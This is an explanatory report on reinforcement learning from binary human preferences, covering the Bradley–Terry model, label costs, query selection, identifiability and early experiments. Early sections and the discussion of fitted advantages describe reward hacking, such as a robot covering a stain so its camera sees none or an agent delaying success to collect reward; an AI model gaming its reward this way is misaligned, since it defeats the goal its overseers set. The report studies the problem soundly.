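# Reinforcement learning from binary human feedback on trajectories: label costs, query selection and noisy answers

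## What does it mean to learn from binary feedback on trajectories?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It receives a number, the reward, after each action in its environment and gradually changes its behaviour to collect higher rewards. Ordinarily, a programmer writes the formula that produces the reward. Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces this formula with human feedback. A person watches recordings of the agent's behaviour and gives simple answers about them, such as "the second was better" or "that one was fine", and the learner infers the goal from these answers. Researchers were building such systems by 2011, mostly for small simulated robots.

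### A robot and a table

Take a robot arm that has to wipe a kitchen table. At any moment the arm and its surroundings are in some state $s$: the joint angles, the grip on the cloth, the picture from the camera. An action $a$ is a small movement of the motors. The policy $\pi$ is the rule by which the robot picks an action in each situation, usually with some randomness, so that $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a probability. One attempt at the table is an episode, and the full sequence of states and actions in it is a trajectory:

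$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_{n-1}, a_{n-1}, s_n)$$

A one-minute wipe at ten actions a second is a trajectory of 600 actions. A segment is a short piece of a trajectory, perhaps two seconds of wiping, which a person can watch as a clip.

Given a reward function $r(s,a)$, the value of a trajectory would be the sum $\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)$, and the best policy would be the one with the highest expected sum. Almost anyone can watch a robot wipe a table twice and say which wipe was better, but writing down $r$ is much harder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses table-cleaning as an example of this difficulty, because the reward has to be a function of the robot's sensors and it is unclear what function that should be. If the programmer gives a point for every patch of table that looks clean to the camera, a robot will score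 very well by spreading its cloth over the stain and stopping there. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes the same failure, usually called reward hacking, in a hypothetical robot vacuum cleaner that covers up the dirt so that its camera no longer sees any. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a set of benchmark tasks for the field, treats such exploitation as something reinforcement learning agents are generally prone to.

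Writing a reward function by hand raises other problems too. The reward usually has to guide the robot as well as define the goal. If the first point comes only when the whole table is clean, a robot that starts with random movements may never earn one. The programmer therefore adds points for touching the table with the cloth, and the robot may then learn to pat the table instead of cleaning it. The designer also has to put numbers on trade-offs, such as how many extra seconds of wiping are acceptable to avoid a scratch. Some outcomes should never happen, but an infinite penalty breaks the standard algorithms, so the designer has to choose a finite one. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) cites a study of simulated cancer treatment in which the patient's death had a reward of −60, though there is no medical reason to choose exactly that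 number. A learner that works from preferences needs only the order of the outcomes, which helps when their values are hard to quantify. In football, the paper points out, a corner is better than a throw-in and worse than a goal, but it is difficult to say by how much.

### The loop

The person who answers is the rater, each question is a query, and each answer is a label. Most systems go through some version of this cycle:

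1. The agent runs its current policy and records the trajectories.
2. The learner picks a query from the recordings: two trajectories or segments to compare, or a single one to judge.
3. The rater watches and answers.
4. The learner stores the recordings together with the label, a 0 or a 1.
5. The learner refits its estimate of what the rater wants to all the labels so far, and adjusts the policy to do better by that estimate.
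6. The new policy produces new behaviour, and the cycle starts again.

Most of the algorithm is in step 5. Some early systems adjusted the policy directly, and some learned to predict which of two actions the rater would favour in a given state. Most of those that Wirth and colleagues surveyed fitted a function that scores behaviour, which this report calls a reward model. A reward model is useful because it can score trajectories the rater has never seen, so the robot can practise for a long time between questions. It is usually fitted with the Bradley–Terry model, in which a larger difference in reward makes the rater more likely to prefer the trajectory with the higher reward.

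Why go round the loop at all, instead of asking every question at the start? Because an untrained robot flails, and comparisons between flails say little about wiping. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag ran into this in their first system, described in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011). Random policies were mostly so uninteresting that an expert would struggle to rank them, so they chose the opening pair by rule: one policy that produced the most varied sensor readings, and another as different from it as possible. (The trick made no real difference after the first few steps.)

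A label applies to the whole recording. A rater who prefers the second of two wipes doesn't say whether the reason was the careful pass over the corner or the absence of a puddle. Working out which states and actions led to the preference is the credit assignment problem, and shorter clips narrow it. Different starting states can also affect the label. If one wipe begins with a coffee spill and the other with a few crumbs, the rater may be responding to the spill. In their survey, Wirth and colleagues wrote that they knew of no algorithm that could handle preferences between trajectories that start in different states. That seems too strong, because the survey covers work by Christiano and colleagues, who compared segments that generally started in different states and reported that their algorithm could handle them.

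### Comparing, judging, scoring, demonstrating

Binary feedback comes in two forms. In a comparison, the rater sees two trajectories, $\tau^1$ and $\tau^2$, and the label is 1 if she prefers $\tau^1$. In a single judgement, she sees one trajectory, and the label is 1 if she judges it good. Single judgements depend on the rater's own standard for "good", which can change over time. If a robot is learning to wipe up spills, she might accept a wipe in the first week, when the robot keeps dropping the cloth, but reject a similar one in the third. Comparisons don't need this standard, but they also don't show whether either trajectory was acceptable, because the rater still picks one when both attempts leave the spill where it was.

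Wirth and colleagues mention a way to turn judgements into comparisons, which is to count every positively rated sequence as preferred to every negatively rated one. Ten good wipes and ten bad ones then yield 100 comparisons from 20 labels. Together these comparisons carry at most 20 bits of information, because they come from 20 yes-or-no answers, and they leave the order within the good ten unknown. Nearly all the early literature is about comparisons. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) presents the second system by Akrour's group, a year after the first, and its queries combine features of judgements and comparisons. The robot demonstrates one new trajectory and the expert says whether it improves on the best so far, which is like judging a single trajectory against a standard that only rises.

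Treating each answer as one bit is a slight simplification. Christiano and colleagues and Lee and colleagues also let the rater call two clips equal or decline to compare them, so an answer can carry more than one bit. An answer that the learner could have predicted carries less than one bit. If the learner is 95% sure of the answer, and that confidence is well calibrated, the expected information is about 0.29 bits.

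A score from 1 to 10 could carry up to 3.3 bits, but Wirth and colleagues leave open whether people can provide the extra information reliably. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people to give than scores in some domains, and just as useful for learning what people wanted.

A demonstration contains far more information than any of these, since a single good wipe includes hundreds of good actions. It is also much harder to provide, because the person has to be able to do the task with the robot's body. Akrour's group came to preferences through swarm robotics, where demonstrations are nearly impossible. Nobody can take the place of one small robot among many, and usually nobody knows what a single robot should do, because the goal concerns the whole swarm. Wirth and colleagues also argue that a learner with only demonstrations cannot improve on the demonstrator,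 because it gets no feedback on its own attempts.

The experiments in *APRIL* show roughly how many answers can replace an expert's demonstration. They compare a preference learner with inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from an expert's trajectory and infers a reward function that would explain it. Inverse reinforcement learning found the optimal policy in its second round on a simulated cancer treatment. It needed seven rounds on average on mountain car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The preference learner had no demonstration and caught up after about 15 answers on both problems. Fifteen yes-or-no answers is a small amount of feedback, and giving it doesn't require an expert who can do the task. But the answers came from a program that never made a mistake, and in both problems the state consists of only two numbers.

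### Three costs

A learner of this kind uses labels, computation, and interactions with the environment. The number of interactions it needs is its sample complexity, and the number of labels it needs is its query complexity. It can often use less of one resource by using more of another.

Labels are usually scarcer than experience, because a person has to watch the behavior to label it, while a simulator can run unattended. If the table robot needs 1,000 hours of simulated practice and a person scores every second of it, that person must give 3.6 million scores. Christiano and colleagues dismiss this direct use of human feedback as prohibitively expensive for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. In a maze experiment in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, the robot tried 70 candidate policies for 2,000 time steps each between one demonstration and the next, or 140,000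 steps of interaction per query.

Whether labels are harder to get than steps depends on the setting, though. On a physical robot, those 140,000 steps take time and wear out motors. Labels are also sometimes available for free. Chess databases hold many games in which annotators have marked moves as excellent or as blunders, and Wirth and colleagues describe a chess program that learned from such marks. Its best results took 2.12 million preferences, which nobody would have collected just to train it. They also complain that many algorithms ignored the difference in effort between labels and steps and required the expert to compare every pair of trajectories they generated.

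Computation matters least, but it can determine which method is practical. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) tested two rules for choosing queries, and the slightly better rule took about ten times as long to compute.

### The first systems

*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011) tested a simulated robot in a maze. The robot had eight infrared sensors with a range of six centimetres, so all the open floor looked the same to it. A scripted teacher preferred whichever policy came closer to the exit or got there sooner. The robot needed 140 demonstrations to reach the exit when the teacher judged every candidate policy, but only 39 on average when a score learned from earlier answers first filtered out the unpromising ones. Each answer held more than one bit, because the teacher placed each new policy in a ranking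 of all the earlier ones, which gives up to 5.3 bits for the thirty-ninth policy. These counts are therefore not directly comparable with the 15 or so answers in *APRIL*.

Wilson and colleagues replaced whole trajectories with short clips, reasoning that people find them easier to assess. Both clips in a query started from the same state, and in three of the four simulated tasks they lasted only 10 or 20 steps. The researchers assumed that the rater prefers the clip closer to what some ideal policy would have done, and their algorithm tried to infer that policy. It succeeded on all four tasks. Choosing the queries carefully helped a great deal on mountain car, where 50 chosen queries worked as well as more than 500 random ones. It helped very little on a task where a jointed pendulum must swing upright, because 25 random queries were already enough.

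Fürnkranz and colleagues developed the most general formal framework of the three groups. It allows for trajectories that cannot be ranked against each other, such as a wipe that is faster but leaves the table wetter. Their algorithm ranked the actions available in each state. In their mountain car and pole-balancing tests, the preferences came from simulated runs with a numeric reward. As they raised the number of available actions from 3 to 17, methods that learned only from a clear best action succeeded less and less often, while the success rate of the version that learned from every clear preference between two actions stayed steady.

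None of the experiments above used a human rater. By 2017 a few systems did, including a real robot arm that learned to hand a bottle to a person who was sitting, walking or running. Wirth and colleagues could not determine how many preferences the arm had used. They estimated that the standard toy problems typically need 5 to 40 preferences, which were nearly always computed from a known reward.

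Numbers that low depend on features, the quantities a learner uses to describe behaviour. If three numbers sum up a wipe (stain left, water left, time taken) and the reward is a weighted sum of them, the learner only has to find three weights. Wilson and colleagues chose their features by hand. For mountain car, these were the position, the speed, and various powers and products of the two. Akrour's group deliberately avoided expert features in *APRIL*, although Christiano and colleagues later described the paper's features as hand-coded. The group's robot sorted its raw sensor and motor readings into clusters, and each trajectory was described by the fraction of time spent in each cluster. This worked with ten readings per time step and fewer than 1,000 clusters. The number of clusters grows exponentially as the sorting gets finer, and it grows faster when the readings can vary in more independent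 ways, so the method would be far from practical for a table-wiping robot with a camera.

Wirth and colleagues concluded that existing methods needed either many preferences or well-chosen features. Christiano and colleagues relied on many preferences and replaced the features with neural networks. Because their raters watched short clips, they collected, by their own estimate, about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group in less than ten times the human time.

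## How does a choice between two clips become a reward function?

To turn labels into a reward function, the learner has to assume something about how people choose. It can then look for the reward function that makes the collected choices most likely.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Let $\hat r(s,a)$ be the reward model's score for a single step, and let $\hat R(\sigma)$ be the sum of these scores over all the steps of a segment $\sigma$. Christiano and colleagues predict that the rater prefers $\sigma^1$ to $\sigma^2$ with probability

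$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^2))}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. The probability of choosing a clip depends only on the difference between the two clips' total rewards. Equal totals give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

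The learner fits the scores by minimising the cross-entropy loss over all stored labels:

$$L = -\sum \left[\, \mu \log \hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + (1-\mu) \log \hat P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1) \,\right]$$

Here $\mu$ is 1 if the rater preferred $\sigma^1$ and 0 if she preferred $\sigma^2$. Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's actual answer, so a confident wrong prediction produces a large term.

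Suppose the table robot wipes fast and leaves a streak in clip A, and wipes slowly and leaves none in clip B. The current reward model gives A a total of 1.2 and B a total of 0.4, so it predicts a 69% chance that the rater prefers A. She prefers B. The loss on this label is $-\ln 0.31 = 1.17$. Its derivative is $\hat P - \mu = 0.69$ with respect to A's total and $-0.69$ with respect to B's, so gradient descent lowers A and raises B by the same amount. If the learner could change the totals directly, a step size of 0.5 would lower A to 0.86 and raise B to 0.75, and the predicted chance that she prefers A would drop to 53%. Had she chosen A, the derivatives would have had the opposite signs and less than half the magnitude (0.31), because the model had already given that answer a 69% chance.

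In practice the learner changes the weights of a neural network, so the scores of similar moments in other clips change too. This also lets the learner work out which moments matter. The comparison pushes down the score of every step in clip A equally, including the good steps before the streak. Steps like those also appear in clips that raters like, which push their scores back up, but streaks mostly don't, so their scores stay low.

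The logistic curve in the formula is one of several possible link functions. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) writes the general form as $P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma(r(\tau_1) - r(\tau_2))$, where $\sigma$ now stands for the link function and $\sigma(0) = 1/2$. The probit model, for example, uses the cumulative curve of the normal distribution.

It is also possible that no curve of this kind is right. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* that people answer unreliably both when two options are nearly identical and when they are too different to compare. In their model, each option lies at some distance from the rater's ideal, and the noise grows with that distance. If the squared distances are 1 and 4, the rater picks the closer option about 67% of the time (with a noise setting of 1 and a logistic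 curve). If they are 101 and 104, the gap is the same, but the probability that she picks the closer option is close to 50%. That seems plausible for two terrible wipes, but like Bradley–Terry, it is an assumption about people.

### What more labels cannot settle

Adding 5 to the score of every step raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount. The difference between the totals stays the same, and so does every predicted probability, so no number of labels can distinguish the old reward function from the new one. Christiano and colleagues therefore shift the scores so that their average is zero.

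Any such gap in the evidence matters only if it changes what the agent does. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) make this test precise by asking whether all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use. The added constant passes if every episode has the same length, because every trajectory then gets the same bonus.

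Adding a constant to every step's reward can change the best policy if the agent's behaviour decides when the episode ends. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a small grid world where each step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every step makes the reward +1, so the best policy is never to reach the goal. Under the Bradley–Terry model, equally long clips would get the same labels in both cases. In the paper's own grid worlds, learning from summed rewards did catastrophically badly until Knox and colleagues added a stopgap fix. They suspect this is partly why researchers so often give every episode a fixed length.

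Labels can also leave open which step of a clip earned the credit. The model compares totals, so moving a point of reward from wringing out the cloth to the first stroke afterwards changes nothing, as long as the two always appear in a clip together. A more general version of this is potential shaping. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, with zero for states that end the episode, and change the reward to

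$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state. (With discounting, $\Phi(s')$ gets a discount factor.) Over a complete trajectory the additions cancel, apart from $-\Phi$ of the starting state. If all episodes start in the same state, comparisons of complete trajectories therefore can't detect the change. Fortunately it never changes which policies are best, although it can make them easier or harder to find. Short clips start and stop in different places, so their totals shift by different amounts, and labels on clips can rule out many of these alternatives. This is a point in favour of clips besides the rater's time.

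### Why perfect answers can be too little

A rater who never makes a mistake may not be ideal. Suppose the robot faces a stain with three possible outcomes: the stain spreads (worth 0), half of it comes off (worth $x$), or the table is clean (worth 1). Gentle wiping always removes half. Hard scrubbing is equally likely to clean the table or spread the stain, so it is worth 0.5 on average. The robot should wipe gently if $x$ is more than 0.5 and scrub if it is less.

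A perfect rater always prefers clean to half-clean and half-clean to spread, whether $x$ is 0.7 or 0.3. A million of her labels therefore contain the same ranking as three, and that ranking doesn't determine what the robot should do.

If a rater follows the Bradley–Terry model, the frequency of her mistakes is evidence of how large the gap in reward between two clips is. She prefers half-clean to spread 67% of the time if $x$ is 0.7, and 57% of the time if $x$ is 0.3. The tipping point is 62%. It takes a little over 400 answers to that one question before 67% and 62% are two standard errors apart. This method relies on the model's assumption that mistakes become rarer as the gap grows, so mistakes unrelated to the gap don't help to estimate it.

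Wang and colleagues prove that if the link function is a hard threshold, so that the labeler always chooses the better trajectory, the best policy can be impossible to determine. In their example, as in the stain problem, two reward functions fit every answer but make opposite actions optimal.

They also prove that the best policy can be indeterminate when answers are noisy but nobody knows the link function, even if the learner knows every answer frequency exactly. The coin flip above happens to escape this. If half-clean beats spread more often than clean beats half-clean, then $x$ is above one half under any link function that rises with the reward difference. Uneven gambles are harder. In Wang and colleagues' example, the best outcome beats the middle one 70% of the time, the middle beats the worst 80% of the time, and the best beats the worst 90.3% of the time. The logistic curve explains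 these numbers if the middle outcome lies 62% of the way from the worst to the best. A curve made of straight pieces explains them equally well with 60%. Offer the robot a gamble with a 61% chance of the best outcome and a 39% chance of the worst, and the two curves disagree on whether to take it. (The paper's appendix prints these odds the wrong way round. As printed, the sure outcome is better under both curves, but swapping them repairs the proof.)

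If the link function could be any rising curve, the same three frequencies would fit a middle outcome anywhere between 50% and 100% of the way up, a much wider range than the gap between 60% and 62%. Wang and colleagues' positive results therefore assume that the learner knows the link function. They also assume that it is nowhere flat, since a nearly flat curve makes each label much less informative.

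Even noise-free preferences can fail to identify the best policy. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, describe a policy that earns 1 in a tenth of its episodes and nothing in the rest, and another that always earns 0.01. The first policy earns ten times as much on average, but a perfect rater prefers its trajectory in only one comparison out of ten. They also prove that preferences between policies can be circular. For example, three wiping policies could each produce wipes of three different values with equal probability: 2, 4 and 9 for A; 1, 6 and 8 for B; and 3, 5 and 7 for C. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in five comparisons out of nine. Xu and colleagues rule out such circles by assuming that a policy's margin of victory grows at least in proportion to its advantage in expected reward.

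These examples all involve chance, but comparing clips can also fail to identify the best behavior in a fully predictable task, as Knox and colleagues show. Comparing complete trajectories from the same start avoids this problem in such a task, because the top-ranked trajectory is the best one. Suppose instead that the rater sees clips of a single step, and that the robot can reach the sink in one awkward step with a reward of −10 or by a detour of two ordinary steps. The detour is better if each ordinary step has a reward of −4, and worse if each has a reward of −6. The rater always prefers an ordinary step to the awkward one in both cases, so her choices can't determine which route is better.

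The problem has come up again for language models. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no algorithm trained only on which of two answers a person chose can always select the model that people would most prefer. Such labels don't show how to weigh a large improvement on one prompt against small losses on others.

### Do people add up the reward?

The formula so far assumes that raters judge a clip by the total reward collected in it. Knox and colleagues think this is wrong. For example, one clip might show a car speeding towards a brick wall, and another a car scraping along the wall as it escapes a crash. The first clip has the higher total reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would still prefer the second.

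They propose that raters judge how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour, which they call its regret. (The word more often means the total reward that a learner loses over all its episodes. Here it is the loss within one clip.) In a task without randomness, a clip from state $s_0$ to state $s_n$ has

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big[\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_n)\Big]$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the most reward that anyone could still collect from state $s$. The bracket adds up what the clip collected and what remains available afterwards. The rest of the model is Bradley–Terry, with lower regret in the place of higher reward.

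Suppose two clips start five steps from the goal in the grid world, where each step has a reward of $-1$. The first clip moves two steps towards the goal, which earns $-2$ and leaves three steps to go, so its regret is $-5 - (-2 - 3) = 0$. The second moves two steps away, which also earns $-2$ but leaves seven steps to go, so its regret is 4. Because the summed rewards are equal, a model based on them predicts a 50% chance that the rater prefers either clip. The regret model predicts a 98% chance that the rater prefers the first.

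When actions have random results, the regret model compares each action's expected value with the best available, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a bad choice even if the ticket wins. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited labels of this kind always determine the set of best policies, even without noise in the labels. Clips with zero regret are exactly those made of optimal actions, so the top-ranked clips show what to do in every state. The proof assumes that the rater can recognise good play, which Knox and colleagues concede is less realistic where she has little expertise.

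The two models were tested on preferences from paid online workers, who learned a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination was worth 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks were worth a dollar or two. After people who misunderstood the game were removed, 1,812 preferences from 50 people remained. The average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. Neither model predicts individual answers very well. A loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving the actual answer a typical probability of 57%, against 54% for summed reward, although answers of "same" have a loss of 0.69 even under a perfect model and so lower both percentages.

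With the whole dataset, the regret model and the summed-reward model both led to near-optimal driving, but with small portions of it the regret model succeeded more often. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than random driving without that batch.

This is decent evidence that people look beyond the reward within a clip, but it doesn't show that they ignore luck, because the game had no randomness. In such a game, judging clips by regret gives the same answers as the simpler habit of judging how much each clip improved or worsened the prospects. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) separates the two ideas and tests whether raters can be steered. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved people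 measurably towards summing rewards. Asking which path showed better decision-making had no significant effect, with nine people in each group. Lessons in calculating summed reward or regret both worked in the game where people learned them, but only the lessons in summing carried over to a new game. Even then, the answers of people taught to sum fitted the summed-reward model less closely than untrained people's answers fitted the regret model.

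Labels that fit a preference model well can still lead to a poor reward function. In the original game, people who had learned to sum rewards gave labels that matched the summed-reward model much better, but the reward functions fitted to those labels produced comparatively poor driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identifiability problems of summed reward.

Most systems still fit summed rewards, however their raters actually choose. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when raters choose by regret instead. An action's advantage is its expected value minus that of the best action, and a clip's regret is the sum of its actions' advantages with the sign reversed. Since both preference formulas add up a score for each action, a learner that expects summed rewards but receives regret-based labels will fit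 the advantage and treat it as the reward. With an exact fit, the agent still finds the best policy, because the best action always scores 0 and all others score less. But the labels don't determine whether a constant has been added to every score. If the scores end up slightly above zero and the episode ends on success, the agent can collect more reward by delaying success.

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to language models' unfinished reasoning, arguing that people prefer a partial answer when they can foresee a good way to continue it.

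### Ties, refusals and good-or-bad labels

When a rater calls two clips equal, Christiano and colleagues set $\mu$ to one half, and training then moves the two totals closer together. In the earlier example, with a prediction of 69% for clip A, the push would be 0.19. Christiano and colleagues drop a pair from the dataset if the rater can't compare the clips, and Knox and colleagues do the same with "can't tell" answers.

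Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, argue that this throws away evidence. A person who can't choose between a fast drive and a safe one may be rational and have two conflicting goals. Their extended Bradley–Terry model gives each trajectory one score per goal and predicts the probability of four answers: better, worse, equal and incomparable. "Incomparable" becomes more likely as the score differences vary more between goals. If one drive is 3 points better on speed and 3 points worse on safety, the total difference is zero, so ordinary Bradley–Terry predicts a toss-up. With reasonable settings (a conflict sensitivity of 1, and propensities of 0.5 for "equal" and 0 for "incomparable"), the extended model gives "incomparable" a probability of 95%. If the drive is 3 points better on both goals, the model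 gives "better" a probability of 88%.

Allowing the extra answer makes the reward function harder to fit. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more goals, no model that behaves sensibly in the extreme cases has a convex loss, so the fitting procedure can stop at a solution that isn't the best one. The designer also has to know in advance how many goals there are.

Good-or-bad labels fit the same framework if we treat the rater's standard as an unseen second trajectory with a fixed total reward $b$. The probability of "good" is then $\sigma(\hat R(\tau) - b)$, and the loss is unchanged. Wang and colleagues' algorithm does something similar with comparisons. It records one trajectory from a random policy at the start, and every later query compares another trajectory with that one. The recorded trajectory can't drift the way a person's standard can.

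### Fitting the policy directly

Some methods skip the reward model. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the policy's own probabilities. The probability of a trajectory's actions is the product of the probabilities that the policy gives to each of them, $\pi(\tau) = \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, and the predicted preference is

$$P(\tau^+ \succ \tau^-) = \frac{\pi(\tau^+)^\alpha}{\pi(\tau^+)^\alpha + \pi(\tau^-)^\alpha}$$

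where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. This is the same formula as before with $\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$ in the place of the reward. Minimising the loss makes the actions in preferred trajectories more likely relative to those in rejected ones.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe contrastive preference learning, a direct method derived from the regret model. It avoids recomputing the best possible behaviour each time the reward estimate changes, which is the main computational burden of fitting regret. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a well-known related method for language models. Zhang and Ying (2025) write in *Sign-SZPO* that methods like DPO often depend on a formula for the best policy that holds only for one-step choices or tasks without randomness, and only with the Bradley–Terry model and a penalty for straying from a reference policy.

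Zhang and Ying's own method needs neither a reward model nor a known link function. It makes a small random change to the policy's weights and records batches of trajectories from the old and the changed policy. The rater says which batch is better on average. The learner takes a majority vote over several comparisons, then moves the weights in the direction of the change if the changed policy won, or in the opposite direction if it lost. The learner ignores the size of the majority, so it doesn't need to know the exact link function.

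This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' lemma, because their rater compares single trajectories. A batch of fifty scrubs shows the rater how often the gamble cleans the table and how often it spreads the stain. The difficulty returns when batches are small, and Zhang and Ying's error bound includes a term that shrinks only as the batches grow, no matter how many votes the learner collects. They acknowledge that people may not be able to average over a large batch accurately.

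## How is an agent trained this way, and how many labels does it take?

An agent's behaviour changes as it learns, so a reward model fitted to one batch of labels soon has to score behaviour that no rater has seen. Labelling, reward-model training and policy training therefore have to happen together. Christiano and colleagues showed how to do this with neural networks in 2017, and most later methods are variations on their design.

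### Three processes side by side

Their algorithm runs the main steps of the loop in three simultaneous processes: training the policy on the predicted reward with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, sending pairs of segments to the rater, and refitting the reward model. No process has to wait for the others, so the table robot would keep practising while the rater decides between two wipes.

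The reward changes while the policy is learning from it, because the reward model keeps training on new labels. A movement that scored well may score badly after a hundred more labels. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose policy gradient algorithms, which learn from the policy's most recent behaviour and then discard it, so the policy doesn't keep learning from an outdated reward model's scores.

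The reward model is an ensemble of three neural networks. Each trains on its own random resample of the labels, so their predictions tend to differ where labels are scarce. The learner puts their scores on a common scale and uses the average as the reward. To choose queries, it draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs and keeps those on which the three predictions vary most, though random pairs worked better on some tasks.

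Raters sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious, which the plain Bradley–Terry model treats as almost impossible. The learner therefore assumes that 10% of the answers are coin flips, and replaces the predicted probability $\hat P$ with

$$0.9\,\hat P + 0.05$$

Suppose the reward model gives clip A a total reward 10 higher than clip B's, and the rater picks B by accident. In the plain model, this label has a loss of 10, and the gradient pushing the two totals together is almost at its maximum of 1. With the allowance for random answers, the loss is 3 and the gradient is less than 0.001, so the label has almost no effect on training. It would have just as little effect if the rater were right and the reward model badly wrong.

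The labelling rate is highest at the start of training. In the robot experiments, a quarter of the labels were for the behaviour of an untrained policy. After that the rate fell steadily, and by two million time steps it was half its initial value.

### What the labels achieved in 2017

Most of the raters were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They read a short description of the task, watched two clips of 1 to 2 seconds, and used the arrow keys to pick the one "in which better things happen". Before rating an Atari game, they played it for five minutes. They took 3 to 5 seconds on average to answer, so an experiment needed 30 minutes to 5 hours of human time. The researchers repeated each task with a scripted teacher, which always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, and with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward.

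On eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a one-legged hopper or a four-legged "ant" travel to the right, agents trained with 700 human labels performed close to those trained on the true reward. With 1,400 scripted labels, agents did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may be easier to learn from because it also gives credit to behaviour that usually comes just before a reward. Depending on the task, human labels were between half as efficient as scripted ones and equally efficient, except on the ant task, where human labels worked much better. The people labelling the ant had been told to prefer one that stands upright, which turned out to be a useful hint.

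Atari games were harder. With 3,300 scripted labels, the agent matched or nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on Pong and on the shooting game BeamRider. On Seaquest and Q\*bert it came close to that level but learned more slowly, and on Breakout and Space Invaders it never matched it. Human contractors gave 5,500 labels per game, which often worked about as well as 3,300 scripted ones. Christiano and colleagues attributed the human labels' lower effectiveness to mistakes, inconsistency between contractors, and an uneven labeling pace, which could concentrate the labels in a few parts of a game.

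Human labels worked worst on Q\*bert, where the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. They worked best on the racing game Enduro, where the agent trained on them beat the one trained on the true reward. An agent that drives at random rarely overtakes anyone, so it rarely earns the true reward, but the raters favoured any progress towards overtaking. All the human results are single runs, while the scripted ones are averages of three or five, so small differences between the two don't mean much.

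The researchers also taught behaviours for which no reward function existed, this time answering the queries themselves. The hopper learned to do backflips and land upright after 900 labels, in less than an hour. A two-legged runner learned to move forward on one leg after 800 labels. In Enduro, the agent learned to drive level with other cars after about 1,300 labels, although changes in the background confused it. These behaviours have no true score, so readers can confirm the successes only by watching the videos.

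*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* estimates that 5,000 Atari labels took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for one run cost about $25. It concludes that reducing the number of labels further would soon bring little benefit. That was reasonable for Atari in 2017, but later experiments on robot manipulation needed up to ten times as many labels.

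### Why clips work better than single frames

A single frame of the table robot shows a cloth on a table, but not whether the cloth is moving towards the stain. Christiano and colleagues tested both clips and single time steps on the robot tasks, and found that single steps would have needed many more comparisons to reach the same results.

Longer clips gave the learner more information per clip but less per frame, so the best length depends on how raters spend their time. With a very short clip, raters spend most of their time understanding the scene, and a few more frames add almost no time. Beyond a certain length, viewing time grows in proportion to the clip. The researchers chose roughly the length at which this begins. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) also found that longer segments beat single steps on a four-legged walking task, with a scripted teacher. A scripted teacher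 needs no time to understand a scene, so the advantage can't come only from how people watch videos.

### A better start

Akrour's group found that an untrained agent's random behavior gives a rater little to compare, and in some tasks practice alone doesn't improve that behavior. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to survive a long series of jumps and ladders before scoring any points. A random agent never gets that far, and it can't learn how to from comparisons between its failures, no matter how many the rater makes.

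*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) starts with recordings of an expert playing each game. The agent first learns to imitate the expert. A rater then compares clips of this imitation, the learner fits a reward model to the answers, and the agent improves on the imitation by reinforcement learning. The demonstrations can also supply labels without a rater. The learner pairs each clip from the agent's first games with a random clip of the expert and records the expert's clip as the better one. The first 500 queries contain 1,000 clips, so this adds 1,000 labels.

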